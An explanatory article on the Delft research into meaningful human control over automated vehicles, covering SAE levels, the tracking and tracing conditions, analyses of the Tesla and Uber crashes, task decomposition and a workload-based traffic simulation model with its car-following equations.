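# Simulating automated drivers in traffic to study human control

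## Automated driving, traffic simulation and meaningful human control

In automated driving, hardware and software (the automation) perform some or all of the task of driving a road vehicle. Most such systems still need a person, who may have to steer, watch the road or take over at short notice. Between 2017 and 2021, a group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands studied what kind of control people keep over these vehicles, and whether it is enough to make anyone responsible when something goes wrong. The group used a definition of control from philosophy, an account of the driver from psychology, and a method from traffic engineering for computing what happens when many vehicles share a road.

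### What the human must do at each level

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The levels are easiest to understand by what the person in the driver's seat has to do at each one.

| Level | What the automation does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drive |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
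| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and step in, with or without a warning |
| 3 | Drives, under set conditions | Take over when the automation requests it |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if it cannot go on | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Nothing |

The set conditions might be a type of road, a range of speeds or a kind of weather. Engineers call them the operational design domain.

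Control becomes a problem at levels 2 and 3. A level 2 driver may not need to use their hands or feet for half an hour, and then has a second or two to notice that the automation is about to fail. A level 3 driver doesn't need to watch the road but has to take over on request. Both levels use the driver as a backup while removing the activity that keeps a driver alert. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) reviews the psychological evidence. Drivers who only monitor lose situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the surrounding traffic is doing and about to do, and they react late and sometimes incoherently. On this account, this happens because human attention fades when a task demands too little of it, not because drivers are lazy.

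### Simulated traffic and driving simulators

A microscopic traffic simulation is a computer model that moves each vehicle separately, in small time steps. At every step a formula called a car-following model sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference between their speeds. Traffic jams form without being programmed when enough vehicles follow the formula on the same road.

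Suppose a line of cars is moving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with 45 metres from one front bumper to the next. The first car brakes. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and covers 37.5 metres in that time, so the second car starts to brake 7.5 metres before the point where the first did. The third car starts to brake 1.5 seconds later, another 7.5 metres back. The point where braking begins therefore moves backwards along the road at 18 km/h, even though every car is still moving forwards. A driver who responds later than the rest has less room left and must brake harder, so the car behind faces a sharper slowdown than the first car's. Far enough back, a driver may have to stop, although the first car only slowed.

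A traffic simulation is easily confused with a driving simulator, in which a real person drives with a steering wheel in front of screens while researchers measure what that person does. The drivers in the traffic simulation are simulated too, and they respond after 1.5 seconds because that value was entered as a setting. The simulation therefore cannot be used to measure how long real drivers take to respond, but it can calculate the effect on thousands of vehicles if they do take that long.

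### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted humans to stay in control of decisions to use lethal force. It won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) aimed to provide one, using self-driving cars as their first example outside the military.

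Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, a person is responsible for an act if the mental process behind it can respond to good reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go out and help a stranger in the street but be unable to go, so their process does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person's process may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's, so the process is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and adapt the two tests into two conditions, both necessary for meaningful human control.

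*Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The behaviour must be one that would have changed to match if the reasons or facts had been different, which a good record does not prove. One of their examples is an image classifier that separates wolves from huskies without error, but does so by detecting snow in the background. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a car that has never hit a jaywalker because it has never met one has not been shown to track the relevant reasons.

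*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver who can't control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for it because they could have refused the drink earlier.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the tracing condition, even though everyone means well. The result is a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but nobody can properly be held responsible for preventing it or answering for it.

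Philosophers disagree about what counts as a responsibility gap. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines it as a situation where no moral agent is responsible. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), the Delft group's synthesis by Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, also counts situations where it is merely unclear who is responsible. This definition is much broader, because it includes unclear cases that a court or an investigator can often resolve. Other philosophers deny that AI creates such gaps, or that they are new.

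A person can steer a vehicle and still lack meaningful control over it, like an operator whose whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. A vehicle can also be under meaningful human control when nobody is steering. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that even a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might qualify, if road designers gave it a separate lane where it would never meet one. Control does not guarantee good behaviour either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is culpable for that reason.

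The definition doesn't specify whose reasons count, and in traffic people's reasons often conflict. A driver in a hurry may want to ignore a stop sign. Calvert and colleagues hope that an automated car would stop anyway, presumably because the reasons of lawmakers and other road users outrank the driver's. Under the theory, society has to decide that ranking.

### Three crashes

Calvert and colleagues, of the Delft group, applied the definition to three crashes. In each one, the automation controlled steering and speed, the company had told the human to watch and intervene, and the human, as far as anyone could establish, intervened too late or not at all. Their account relied on early reports, so it needs checking against the final ones from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB determines probable causes and does not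 assign legal blame.

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a semitrailer at 74 mph as the truck turned left across the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's package of level 2 features, had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes but had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. Calvert and colleagues write that an impaired sensor appeared to be the problem. In its final report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB instead explained that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. The board attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's inattention, which resulted from overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed, because it let the driver disengage for minutes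 at a time and use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla did not intend it.

If anything, this correction helps the Delft argument. A mechanic can replace a broken sensor, but a system that works as designed and cannot recognise crossing trucks needs the driver to watch for them throughout the trip. The NTSB also judged steering-wheel pressure a poor measure of attention, since driving is mostly visual and a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere.

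The second crash killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental automation, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Working from the preliminary report, Calvert and colleagues say that the system detected her, classed her as an anomaly and ignored her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) corrects this too. The system tracked her for the 5.6 seconds before impact but kept switching her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time, it dropped her earlier positions from its calculation, so it never predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

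The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, by design, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that second it still did not apply emergency braking, because Uber allowed this only when it would prevent a crash, and by then it could only have made the crash less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference.

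The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so it is hard to call the task impossible. The board's findings better support the claim that people are bad at staying attentive to automation that nearly always works. It called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency" and faulted Uber for having no effective measures against it. Billeaud and Snow (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, reported for the Associated Press that she was nevertheless charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

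The third crash adds little. In May 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, and its driver suffered minor injuries. Calvert and colleagues had only police statements reported in the press as evidence. They suggest that unclear road markings caused the crash, but note that this is unconfirmed.

Calvert and colleagues argue that if control just means operating the vehicle, there is no gap in control, because the automation operates it until the driver does. They find a gap by applying the two requirements. They say tracking failed in all three cases because the cars did not brake for obstacles that people would plainly want them to brake for. Tracing failed as well. The drivers could be expected to know that others would blame them, but hardly to know how badly they would monitor the automation. The manufacturers knew the limits of their systems well enough to write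 warnings about them, but seem to have treated the warnings as a transfer of responsibility to the driver. The case of the programmers and the commanders has the same problem.

The tracing half of that argument is more convincing than the tracking half, which comes close to inferring a lack of control from the crash itself. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only sufficient responsiveness, and Calvert and colleagues concede that humans in full control might have crashed too. They also infer from disclaimers what manufacturers felt responsible for, and three notorious crashes cannot show how common the gap is.

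### Why the Delft project wanted traffic models

The crash analysis was one product of the project "Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems", which the Dutch research council partly funded. According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, the project's philosophers worked out what meaningful human control requires in driving and how it bears on moral and legal responsibility. Its psychologists studied whether drivers have the abilities and motivation that such control depends on. Its traffic engineers studied how to achieve this control, while also making traffic more efficient, on roads where human drivers and automated vehicles constantly react to one another.

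The philosophy was not enough on its own, because it is, in the group's words, "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory". Engineers cannot build a car to the specification "respond to the relevant reasons", so the project later worked to divide driving into components and to score human control numerically.

The psychological findings about drivers were mostly discouraging. The researchers compared the skills that each SAE level demands with the skills that drivers have and found a critical mismatch, especially around level 3. They also held a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who complained that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that car buyers understand the driver-assistance features they have bought. The examiners urged the industry not to make monitoring a key part of the driver's job, because it takes extensive training and a temperament that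 not everybody has.

Crash reports and discussion groups deal with one driver at a time, but a driver who takes over late from the automation and brakes hard makes the drivers behind brake too. Whether a way of handing over control is acceptable depends partly on how it affects those drivers, which a traffic model can simulate without putting anyone in danger.

The project had also planned a large driving-simulator study of how people respond when the automation asks them to take over. The Covid-19 pandemic reduced it to two trial runs, each with one of the lead researchers as the only participant. Most applications of the framework therefore rested on desk research and simulation, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues list as a limitation.

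## How driving is divided into components and tasks

To brake for an obstacle, a car's driving system must detect the obstacle, decide to brake and apply the brakes. In a manually driven car, the driver's eyes, brain and foot do this. With partial automation, software may do it while a person is supposed to check the software, which makes it hard to say who controls what. *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) divides the driving system into core components so that an investigator can trace the chain of control from the vehicle's movement back to a person. The framework is intended for manufacturers, software developers, licensing authorities and researchers who want to project the effects of automation.

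### Vehicle, driver, infrastructure and environment

The components fall into four categories, of which the vehicle and the driver get most of the attention. *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving* (Calvert and Mecacci, 2020) adopts the same four for a study of automated cars on city streets. Its list illustrates what counts as a component.

| Category | Components |
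|---|---|
| Vehicle | Basic sensors such as the speedometer; sensors that perceive the surroundings (radar, cameras, ultrasound); information sent by other vehicles and by the road; pedals, steering wheel and gears; the automation |
| Driver | Personal attributes and current state (stressed, inattentive, distracted); perception; thinking and deciding, which includes goals, plans, reasons and moral understanding |
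| Infrastructure | Road geometry; the layout of intersections; road sensors; traffic signals |
| Environment | Weather and other outside conditions |

Traffic has no category of its own because it consists of drivers and vehicles. Calvert and Mecacci leave out the engine and drivetrain because they presume these work, and weather because they assume it is too mild to matter. Another study might need to include these factors.

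In *A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation with automated vehicles*, Calvert, van Arem and van Lint (2020) cite the components framework for the order of the components, from perception through mental processing and decision to action. In a manually driven car, the driver performs the whole sequence, within the physical limits of the vehicle. In a highly automated car, sensors handle perception, software handles processing and decision, and actuators (the devices that work the brakes, throttle and steering) carry out the action. At the levels in between, both sequences run simultaneously in the same car. Calvert and Mecacci therefore describe the controller of a partially automated vehicle as an interaction between the driver and the automation.

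The Uber crash in Tempe shows why it helps to separate the steps. The car's perception worked at least in part, but its processing failed, and a design rule then held back its action. The operator, who was supposed to carry out the same steps, was not watching the road. Saying only that the car did not stop would obscure the fact that different people were behind these failures, some of whom had made their decisions months earlier.

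### Michon's three levels of control

The Delft papers divide driving into three levels of control, because a list of components doesn't distinguish deciding to drive to work from deciding to press the brake. The psychologist John Michon published this scheme in 1985. Strategic control is planning a trip, such as choosing a route or choosing between car and train. Tactical control covers manoeuvres such as overtaking or merging. Operational control is the physical handling of the vehicle from moment to moment. Decisions at one level create tasks at the level below. For example, a driver who plans to leave the motorway at the next exit has to change lanes, which requires turning the wheel.

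In their paper on the three crashes, Calvert and colleagues focus on operational control because its failure immediately sends the vehicle somewhere it should not go. But a person can lose operational control and keep another kind. In *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) reason that a person has lost control of a vehicle only when it responds to none of their plans, manoeuvres or physical actions. A driver turns the wheels through a steering wheel, a shaft and a rack. A passenger who tells a driverless car where to go also has strategic control over it, through a much longer chain that includes the people who designed the car to obey such commands.

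Operational control can pass to another vehicle. In a platoon, trucks follow one another closely and coordinate their speeds wirelessly, so the leading truck directly influences how the next one moves. The drivers of the following trucks have little or no operational control, but current systems require them to monitor their own trucks and be ready to take over.

Automation has mostly taken over driving from the lowest level of Michon's scheme upwards. At automation levels 1 and 2, as Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe them, the system accelerates, brakes and steers, while the driver still handles overtaking, merging and roundabouts. This poses a small problem for a theory about human reasons, because people's values and their purpose in travelling matter mainly at the strategic level. The group's literature review found a "huge gap" in knowledge about how people and automation interact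 at that level. Research on operational and tactical tasks is growing, and it suggests that drivers cannot always do what the automation requires of them.

### Braking behind a slower lorry

Suppose a car is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 100 metres behind a lorry travelling at 20 metres per second. The car gains 10 metres on the lorry every second, so they will collide in 10 seconds if neither changes speed. Traffic engineers call this interval the time to collision.

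Under manual control, the driver makes every decision when the car approaches a lorry. The driver sees the lorry, judges that it is slower and chooses between following and overtaking. This choice is tactical, though it may have a strategic reason, such as an exit coming up in a kilometre. The driver decides to follow and presses the brake pedal, and the brakes slow the car. Infrastructure and environment also matter, since overtaking needs a free lane and a wet road lengthens the braking distance.

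At level 2, radar measures the gap and the closing speed, software works out how hard to brake, and the actuators apply the brakes. The driver may still decide to overtake. If all goes well, the driver does not have to act, but must still watch the lorry and check whether the car has detected it. This second task does not exist in manual driving, and it is hard because, for the first few seconds, a car that is about to brake behaves exactly like one that has not detected the lorry. The driver can wait to find out which it is, while the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second, or brake early and give up much of the benefit of the automation. To choose well, the driver also needs to know what the system can recognise. A Tesla driver in 2016, for example, would have had to know that Autopilot was not designed to identify a truck crossing the road.

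Automating part of the driving task can also make the rest harder. If the automation controls speed while the driver steers, as at level 1, the driver has to adjust the steering to the automation's speed changes. Calvert and colleagues therefore expect steering to take more mental effort in such a car. Controlling speed takes less effort, but still some, because the driver has to monitor it.

At level 3, the automation performs the entire manoeuvre. SAE's definition requires the person in the driver's seat to respond to takeover requests and to relevant failures elsewhere in the vehicle. If the automation is not designed for heavy rain, and heavy rain begins just as the car closes in on the lorry, the system issues a takeover request. It can hand over control of the brakes instantly, but it cannot transfer its information about the road to the driver. A driver who was reading has to look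 up, find the lorry and judge its speed before deciding what to do. If that takes four seconds and nothing slows the car in the meantime, the car will have used up 40 of the 100 metres.

The Delft papers are inconsistent about what the level 3 driver was doing before the request. In the crash paper, Calvert and colleagues group levels 1 to 3 together and assign monitoring to the driver at all three. In the traffic paper, they first give the level 3 driver an "active and continuous role of monitoring", then count level 3 among the highly automated vehicles in which sensors and software do everything. SAE does not require the driver to watch the road at level 3. The difference matters for a simulation because a driver who has been monitoring already carries some mental load and has some idea where the lorry is. The two experiments in the traffic paper avoid the problem by using level 2 vehicles.

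At level 4, the automation brakes behind the lorry and, if it cannot handle the rain, brings the car to a safe stop. No human takes part in either action. People still influence the driving through its settings, because even a fully automated car needs a preferred speed and following distance. The user may select these, or the manufacturer may fix them in the software, in which case a designer's choices determine how the car brakes. The crash paper therefore names the designer of the automation as the person who might have meaningful human control at levels 4 and 5, and both the driver and the designer at levels 1 to 3. It adds that the vehicle should also respond to society's reasons, which it receives through roads, signs and regulations.

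### Counting what the driver has to do

In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) tried to quantify these shifts. They sorted driving tasks using the engineer Jens Rasmussen's classification, which is based on how much thought a task takes. Skill-based tasks, such as smooth braking by an experienced driver, need no conscious attention. Rule-based tasks require the driver to consciously apply a learned rule, such as who has priority at a junction. Knowledge-based tasks require the driver to work out a response to an unfamiliar situation, such as the car starting to skid.

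Heikoop and colleagues' baseline was a driver who has just passed a European driving test. They extracted 128 skills from a European working group's standards for driving tests and 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Nobody had compiled a list of knowledge-based tasks, so they assembled 65 from documents about advanced driving courses. They then estimated how many tasks of each kind would remain at each SAE level.

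| SAE level | Skill-based | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1 | 114–127 | 250–255 | 65–81 |
| 2 | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3 | 43–114 | 66–250 | 34–81 |
| 4 | 0–40 | 29–51 | 0 or more |
| 5 | 0–39 | 0–29 | Perhaps 0 |

The ranges reflect differences between systems. At level 1, automatic emergency braking takes over a single skill, while adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, takes over several. At level 3, a system that works only in motorway traffic jams may leave the driver with as many tasks as level 2 does, while one that works almost everywhere leaves the driver little to do beyond preparations such as checking the tyres and oil. Heikoop and colleagues mark most of the figures for levels 4 and 5 as uncertain.

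By this count, level 2 automation relieves the driver of 14 skill-based and 4 rule-based tasks but adds 16 knowledge-based ones, so the total falls only from 447 to 445. The new tasks include cooperating with the system, understanding which tasks are the driver's and which are the system's, and knowing when it is safe to do something else. The total is a crude measure because it adds together different kinds of task, but it suggests that a car can steer and brake for itself without leaving its driver much less to do. Heikoop and colleagues also point out that the first tasks to be automated, such as accelerating and braking, are ones people already perform well.

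The mismatch that Heikoop and colleagues found is worst at level 3. In ordinary use, a level 3 driver may need only 43 of the 128 skills. But the driver is also the fallback, so when the automation signals for help, the requirements return to those of level 0. The driver then needs the other 85 skills at short notice, possibly after months without practice. The researchers expect unused skills to fade, so that a driver has to think through something that was once automatic when there is least time to think. They call the reliance on a human fallback "misplaced" and suggest that designers, or perhaps control-room operators, would be better candidates for responsibility than drivers.

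That conclusion is probably right, but the numbers add little support for it. Checking the oil counts for as much as an emergency stop. Heikoop and colleagues had hardly any research to draw on, so they arrived at most of the figures above level 0 by reasoning about what the systems do, and they did not test the framework on drivers. The baseline is also a little odd, since a newly licensed driver has normally not taken an advanced course. It lists what a driver might need to do, and a new driver may not be able to do all of it. The evidence that skills fade comes from earlier research on automation. The mismatch follows from the definition of level 3, under which people can stop driving but are still expected to drive well on request.

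Heikoop and colleagues also conclude that level 3 fails the tracking requirement, because the automation requires more of drivers than they can intend, let alone perform. This argument fits tracing better, since whether a driver has the capacity for the role is a matter of tracing. Tracking concerns whether the vehicle responds to human reasons, which it could do even with an incapable driver.

### How the components reached traffic simulation

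In their 2022 synthesis of the project, Santoni de Sio and colleagues write that the decomposition was also used to study the "virtual operation of Automated Driver in traffic flow simulation". They cite no paper for this and do not explain the phrase. Because it mentions "traffic flow simulation", it most likely means that the researchers ran simulated automated vehicles, with simulated people in them, on a simulated road. "Virtual operation" alone could also suggest a person steering a car remotely or sitting in a driving simulator.

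The most likely candidate for that study is the 2020 traffic paper by Calvert and colleagues. The same grant partly funded it, and two of its three authors, Calvert and van Arem, also wrote the components paper and the synthesis. It cites the components framework, under an earlier title, for the sequence from perception to action. It also divides driving tasks between a human and an automated control system and simulates the moment when tasks pass from one to the other. The group seems to have had traffic in mind from the start, since "traffic flow" is a keyword of *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*.

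Still, the link between the components and the simulation is partly an inference. The synthesis lists three papers under Calvert's name in its references, but not the traffic paper. More importantly, Calvert and colleagues took task demand (the mental effort that driving requires), situation awareness and their effects on reaction time from a traffic model that van Lint and others published in 2018, before the components paper appeared. They describe their own work as an extension of that model to automated vehicles. The components framework gave them, at most, a way of thinking about who does what, rather than the variables that the simulation calculates.

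Several components have no counterpart in the simulated driver. Calvert and Mecacci's list includes goals, reasons and moral understanding, whereas the driver in the traffic model has a mental workload, a degree of awareness and some driving preferences. In the first of the traffic paper's two experiments, the driver cannot overtake, because the road has a single lane. A model like this can help show whether a driver would be able to take over in time, which matters for tracing, but not whether the driver understands their moral responsibility or whether the car is responding to the right people's reasons. According to the traffic paper, whether drivers of automated vehicles can keep meaningful human control is "a question to be answered by others", perhaps with some help from simulation.

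The question was still open two years later, when Santoni de Sio and colleagues listed traffic simulations as future research. These would assess "value sensitive driving strategies", include transitions of control and make it possible to verify tracking and tracing. This suggests the project had not yet run any. Calvert and Mecacci had come closest, with a simulation that scores how well an automated car respects human reasons as it overtakes a cyclist, but it covers only one encounter on one street rather than the flow of traffic.

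The same list calls for driving-simulator studies with real people, and *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes one. Participants overtook other vehicles on a two-way road in a simulated car that controlled its own speed and shared the steering with them. The researchers compared the participants' driving with how much control they felt they had. They studied only the driver, not the manufacturers and regulators who, on the Delft account, may also be in control.

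## How the model turns mental workload into driving behaviour

A traffic simulation needs an acceleration for each vehicle at each time step. In their 2020 traffic paper, Calvert and colleagues calculate it for a human driver, starting from mental workload. They add up the mental effort the driver's current tasks require (total task demand) and divide this by the effort the driver can supply to get task saturation, which determines situation awareness. Drivers with reduced awareness respond late and misjudge both the gap to the car ahead and how fast they are closing in on it. A car-following formula uses these misjudged values to calculate the acceleration. The car then moves, the gap changes and the calculation starts again.

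The chain comes largely from *A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation* (van Lint and Calvert, 2018), where it was designed for drivers of conventional cars.

### Fixed and calculated reaction times

In most traffic models, a driver's reaction time stays fixed for the whole trip. The modeller may give every driver the same value or draw each driver's value from a statistical distribution. Modellers call such a parameter exogenous because it is set outside the model. It can represent differences between drivers, but not a driver whose reactions slow when the phone rings. Van Lint and Calvert cite measurements of real traffic in which behaviour varied widely, both between drivers and over time for a single driver.

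The alternative is to calculate the reaction time from the driver's situation, which makes it endogenous. Some earlier models calculated a single aspect of driving this way. In one, drivers want a longer headway when following becomes too difficult, and the difficulty depends on how their actual headway compares with the one they want. Van Lint and Calvert generalised the approach to reaction times, perception errors and driving preferences. This approach suits the study of automation because a takeover request changes a driver's tasks instantly, and Calvert and colleagues doubt that a single distribution of reaction times could capture the consequences.

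Even when the model calculates reaction time itself, the result depends on numbers that somebody entered earlier in the calculation. Van Lint and Calvert acknowledge this in a way, since they want a descriptive model, which predicts that driving gets worse under certain conditions and need not explain why. Calvert and colleagues make the stronger claim that models with fixed parameters take as input what they are meant to produce, whereas theirs captures the interaction at its source. Yet they write that they selected their awareness settings "to allow the framework to produce the desired behavior that is expected", which introduces much the same circularity at an earlier step.

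### What the model takes from Fuller and Endsley

According to the psychologist Ray Fuller, drivers continually compare how demanding the task seems with how capable they feel. The difference is their perceived safety margin, and when it becomes uncomfortably small, they slow down or drop back. Fuller first thought that drivers aim for a constant level of risk, but later allowed the acceptable level to vary with circumstances. The real margin is usually smaller than the perceived one because drivers tend to overestimate their ability and underestimate the task's demands.

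Van Lint and Calvert took from Fuller the comparison of demand with capacity and the idea that overloaded drivers compensate. In some of their simulations, when a driver's saturation passes a threshold, the desired speed falls, the desired time gap grows, or both. It is unclear whether the drivers in the 2020 experiments compensate in this way. Calvert and colleagues write that workload and awareness influence the desired speed and time gap, but their experimental set-up contains formulas only for perception errors and reaction time.

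The idea of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley's theory and has three stages: noticing the relevant things, understanding them and anticipating what they will do. The stages can fail separately. A driver stuck behind a large truck cannot see much of the road but may still understand what is visible. In heavy rain, a driver may see every car but struggle to judge how far away they are.

Van Lint and Calvert define a variable for each stage. In the simulations, though, a single number between 0 and 1 represents awareness, and it affects only how well the driver judges distances and speeds and how soon the driver responds. The simulated driver always knows there is a car ahead, so the simulations leave out failures like the one in Tempe, where the operator was not watching the road.

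The model also leaves out anticipation, so its simulated drivers are probably less stable than real ones. An earlier modelling study, *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, gave simulated drivers reaction times and random estimation errors, then let them look several vehicles ahead and extrapolate. This anticipation essentially cancelled the destabilising effects of the delays and errors. The drivers could avoid accidents in complex traffic even when their reaction times were longer than their headways.

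### The car-following formula

Underneath the psychology, or on top of it in van Lint and Calvert's scheme, is an idealised driver who sees everything correctly. This driver follows IDM+, an adaptation of a widely used formula called the Intelligent Driver Model:

acceleration = a × min[ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ , 1 − (d/s)² ]

d = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here "min" means the smaller of the two expressions in the brackets.

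| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the 2020 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| a | Maximum acceleration | 3 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable rate of braking | 3 m/s² |
| v | Current speed | Changes |
| v₀ | Speed the driver wants on a clear road | 35 m/s |
| s | Gap to the vehicle ahead | Changes |
| d | Gap the driver wants | Calculated from the second line |
| s₀ | Gap the driver keeps at a standstill | 8 m |
| T | Time gap the driver wants while moving | 1.2 s |
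| Δv | Closing speed: own speed minus that of the vehicle ahead | Changes |

The first expression in the brackets describes driving on a clear road. At half the desired speed it equals 0.94, so the car accelerates at nearly its maximum, and at the desired speed it equals zero. The second expression, which concerns the car ahead, is positive when the gap is larger than the driver wants and negative when it is smaller. The formula uses the smaller of the two values, so the more cautious one sets the acceleration. The original Intelligent Driver Model applied both at once, which, according to van Lint and Calvert, made it harder to reproduce the amount of traffic real roads carry.

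The desired gap has three parts. At 35 metres per second (126 km/h) behind a car moving at the same speed, the first two are 8 metres and the distance travelled in 1.2 seconds, which add up to 50 metres. If the driver is closing in at 5 metres per second, the third part adds another 29 metres so that the driver can slow down comfortably.

Suppose the car is following at a time headway of 2.4 seconds, which at this speed is a gap of 84 metres, ignoring the length of the car in front. The gap is larger than the driver wants and the car is already at its desired speed, so the acceleration is zero. If the car ahead slows down, the desired gap grows with the closing speed. It reaches 84 metres at a closing speed of about 5.8 metres per second, and the driver brakes if the closing speed rises above that.

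Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues, in *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?* (2026), print the ratio of the gaps correctly, as above. Both Delft papers invert it, dividing the actual gap by the desired one, which would make a car brake harder the further it was from the car ahead. This error is almost certainly in the text and not in the simulations, because van Lint and Calvert's discussion of their results fits only the correct version. They define the speed difference as the leader's speed minus the follower's, which would require a minus sign before the last term of d.

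The idealised driver in principle never hits the car ahead if its perception is immediate and accurate. Collisions become possible only when the psychological part of the model delays or distorts what the driver perceives. Van Lint and Calvert deliberately kept the driving formula separate from the psychological part, so that researchers could replace either without rebuilding the other.

### From tasks to task saturation

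Task demand is a fraction of a standard driver's capacity, which is set to 1. In the 2020 experiments, a driver has at most two tasks: following the car ahead and taking over from the automation. Steering does not count as a task because the simulated road has a single lane.

For each task, the model needs a curve that converts something the simulation already calculates, such as the time headway, into mental effort. Van Lint and Calvert call this curve a fundamental diagram of task demand. Calvert and colleagues assume that following becomes more demanding as the headway shrinks. They set the demand at 0.8 for a headway of 0.6 seconds, 0.6 for 2 seconds and 0.4 for 4 seconds or more, with a maximum of 1.0, presumably at a headway of zero. Straight lines connect these points.

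The equation in the accepted manuscript does not match those lines because each sloping part slopes in the wrong direction. Demand rises with the headway and then drops abruptly at the next threshold. The journal version appears to repeat the error, and the 2018 paper has a similar one.

| Time headway | Demand on the straight lines | Demand from the printed equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 0.80 | 1.00 |
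| 2.0 s | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2.4 s | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 4.0 s | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The reported results suggest that the simulation used the straight lines rather than the printed equation. For manual drivers, Calvert and colleagues report a steady demand of 0.6 at a headway of 2.4 seconds and below 0.5 at 4 seconds, whereas the equation would give a higher demand at the longer headway. According to Punzo and colleagues, later work at Delft replaced the straight lines with a single exponential curve.

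When automation controls the speed, the model reduces the mental demand of following another vehicle. Calvert and colleagues multiply this demand by 0.85 at automation levels 1 and 2, 0.5 at level 3 and 0.25 at levels 4 and 5, values they call arbitrary. In their general framework, the reduction can also depend on the traffic and the driver's skill, but the experiments use these constants.

A takeover request adds the second task:

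takeover demand = 1.2 × (1 − t/D)

where t is the time since the request and D is how long the driver needs to adjust. The demand jumps to 1.2 at the request and falls steadily to zero. Calvert and colleagues base the general shape on research into mental workload, but describe their assumptions here as arbitrary too. They chose a starting value above 1 because they assume that an unexpected request demands more than a driver can give. In their experiments, control passes to the driver at the moment of the request, so there is no warning period in which to recover.

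Task saturation is the sum of the two demands divided by the driver's capacity. When van Lint and Calvert varied drivers' skill, they set capacity between 0.8 for the weakest drivers and 1.2 for the most skilled. The 2020 experiments keep the drivers alike, which makes the effects of a takeover easier to see but removes the slowest drivers, who might matter most.

### From saturation to awareness

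Awareness is highest at moderate saturation, because drivers with too little to do become inattentive and those with too much to do become overloaded. Calvert and colleagues set awareness at 0.5 when saturation is zero. It rises linearly to 1.0 at a saturation of 0.5, stays there up to 0.8, then falls linearly to 0.5 at a saturation of 2.0 and remains at that level. The 2018 simulations included only the effect of overload.

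The printed equation is also wrong here for low saturation. It makes awareness rise from 1.0 to 1.5 as saturation goes from zero to 0.5, although the maximum awareness is 1.0. The text instead describes a loss of awareness through inattention. The results agree with the text, since the manual driver with the 4-second headway starts with an awareness below 1.0 (the straight line gives 0.9).

With these settings, the inattention branch has little effect at level 2, although it should matter a great deal for drivers who only monitor the automation. At a headway of 2.4 seconds, following has a demand of 0.56, which the discount for level 2 reduces to 0.48. Awareness is then about 0.98, so a simulated person who supervises the automation is almost as aware of the traffic as one who drives. At level 3, the same calculation gives an awareness of 0.78.

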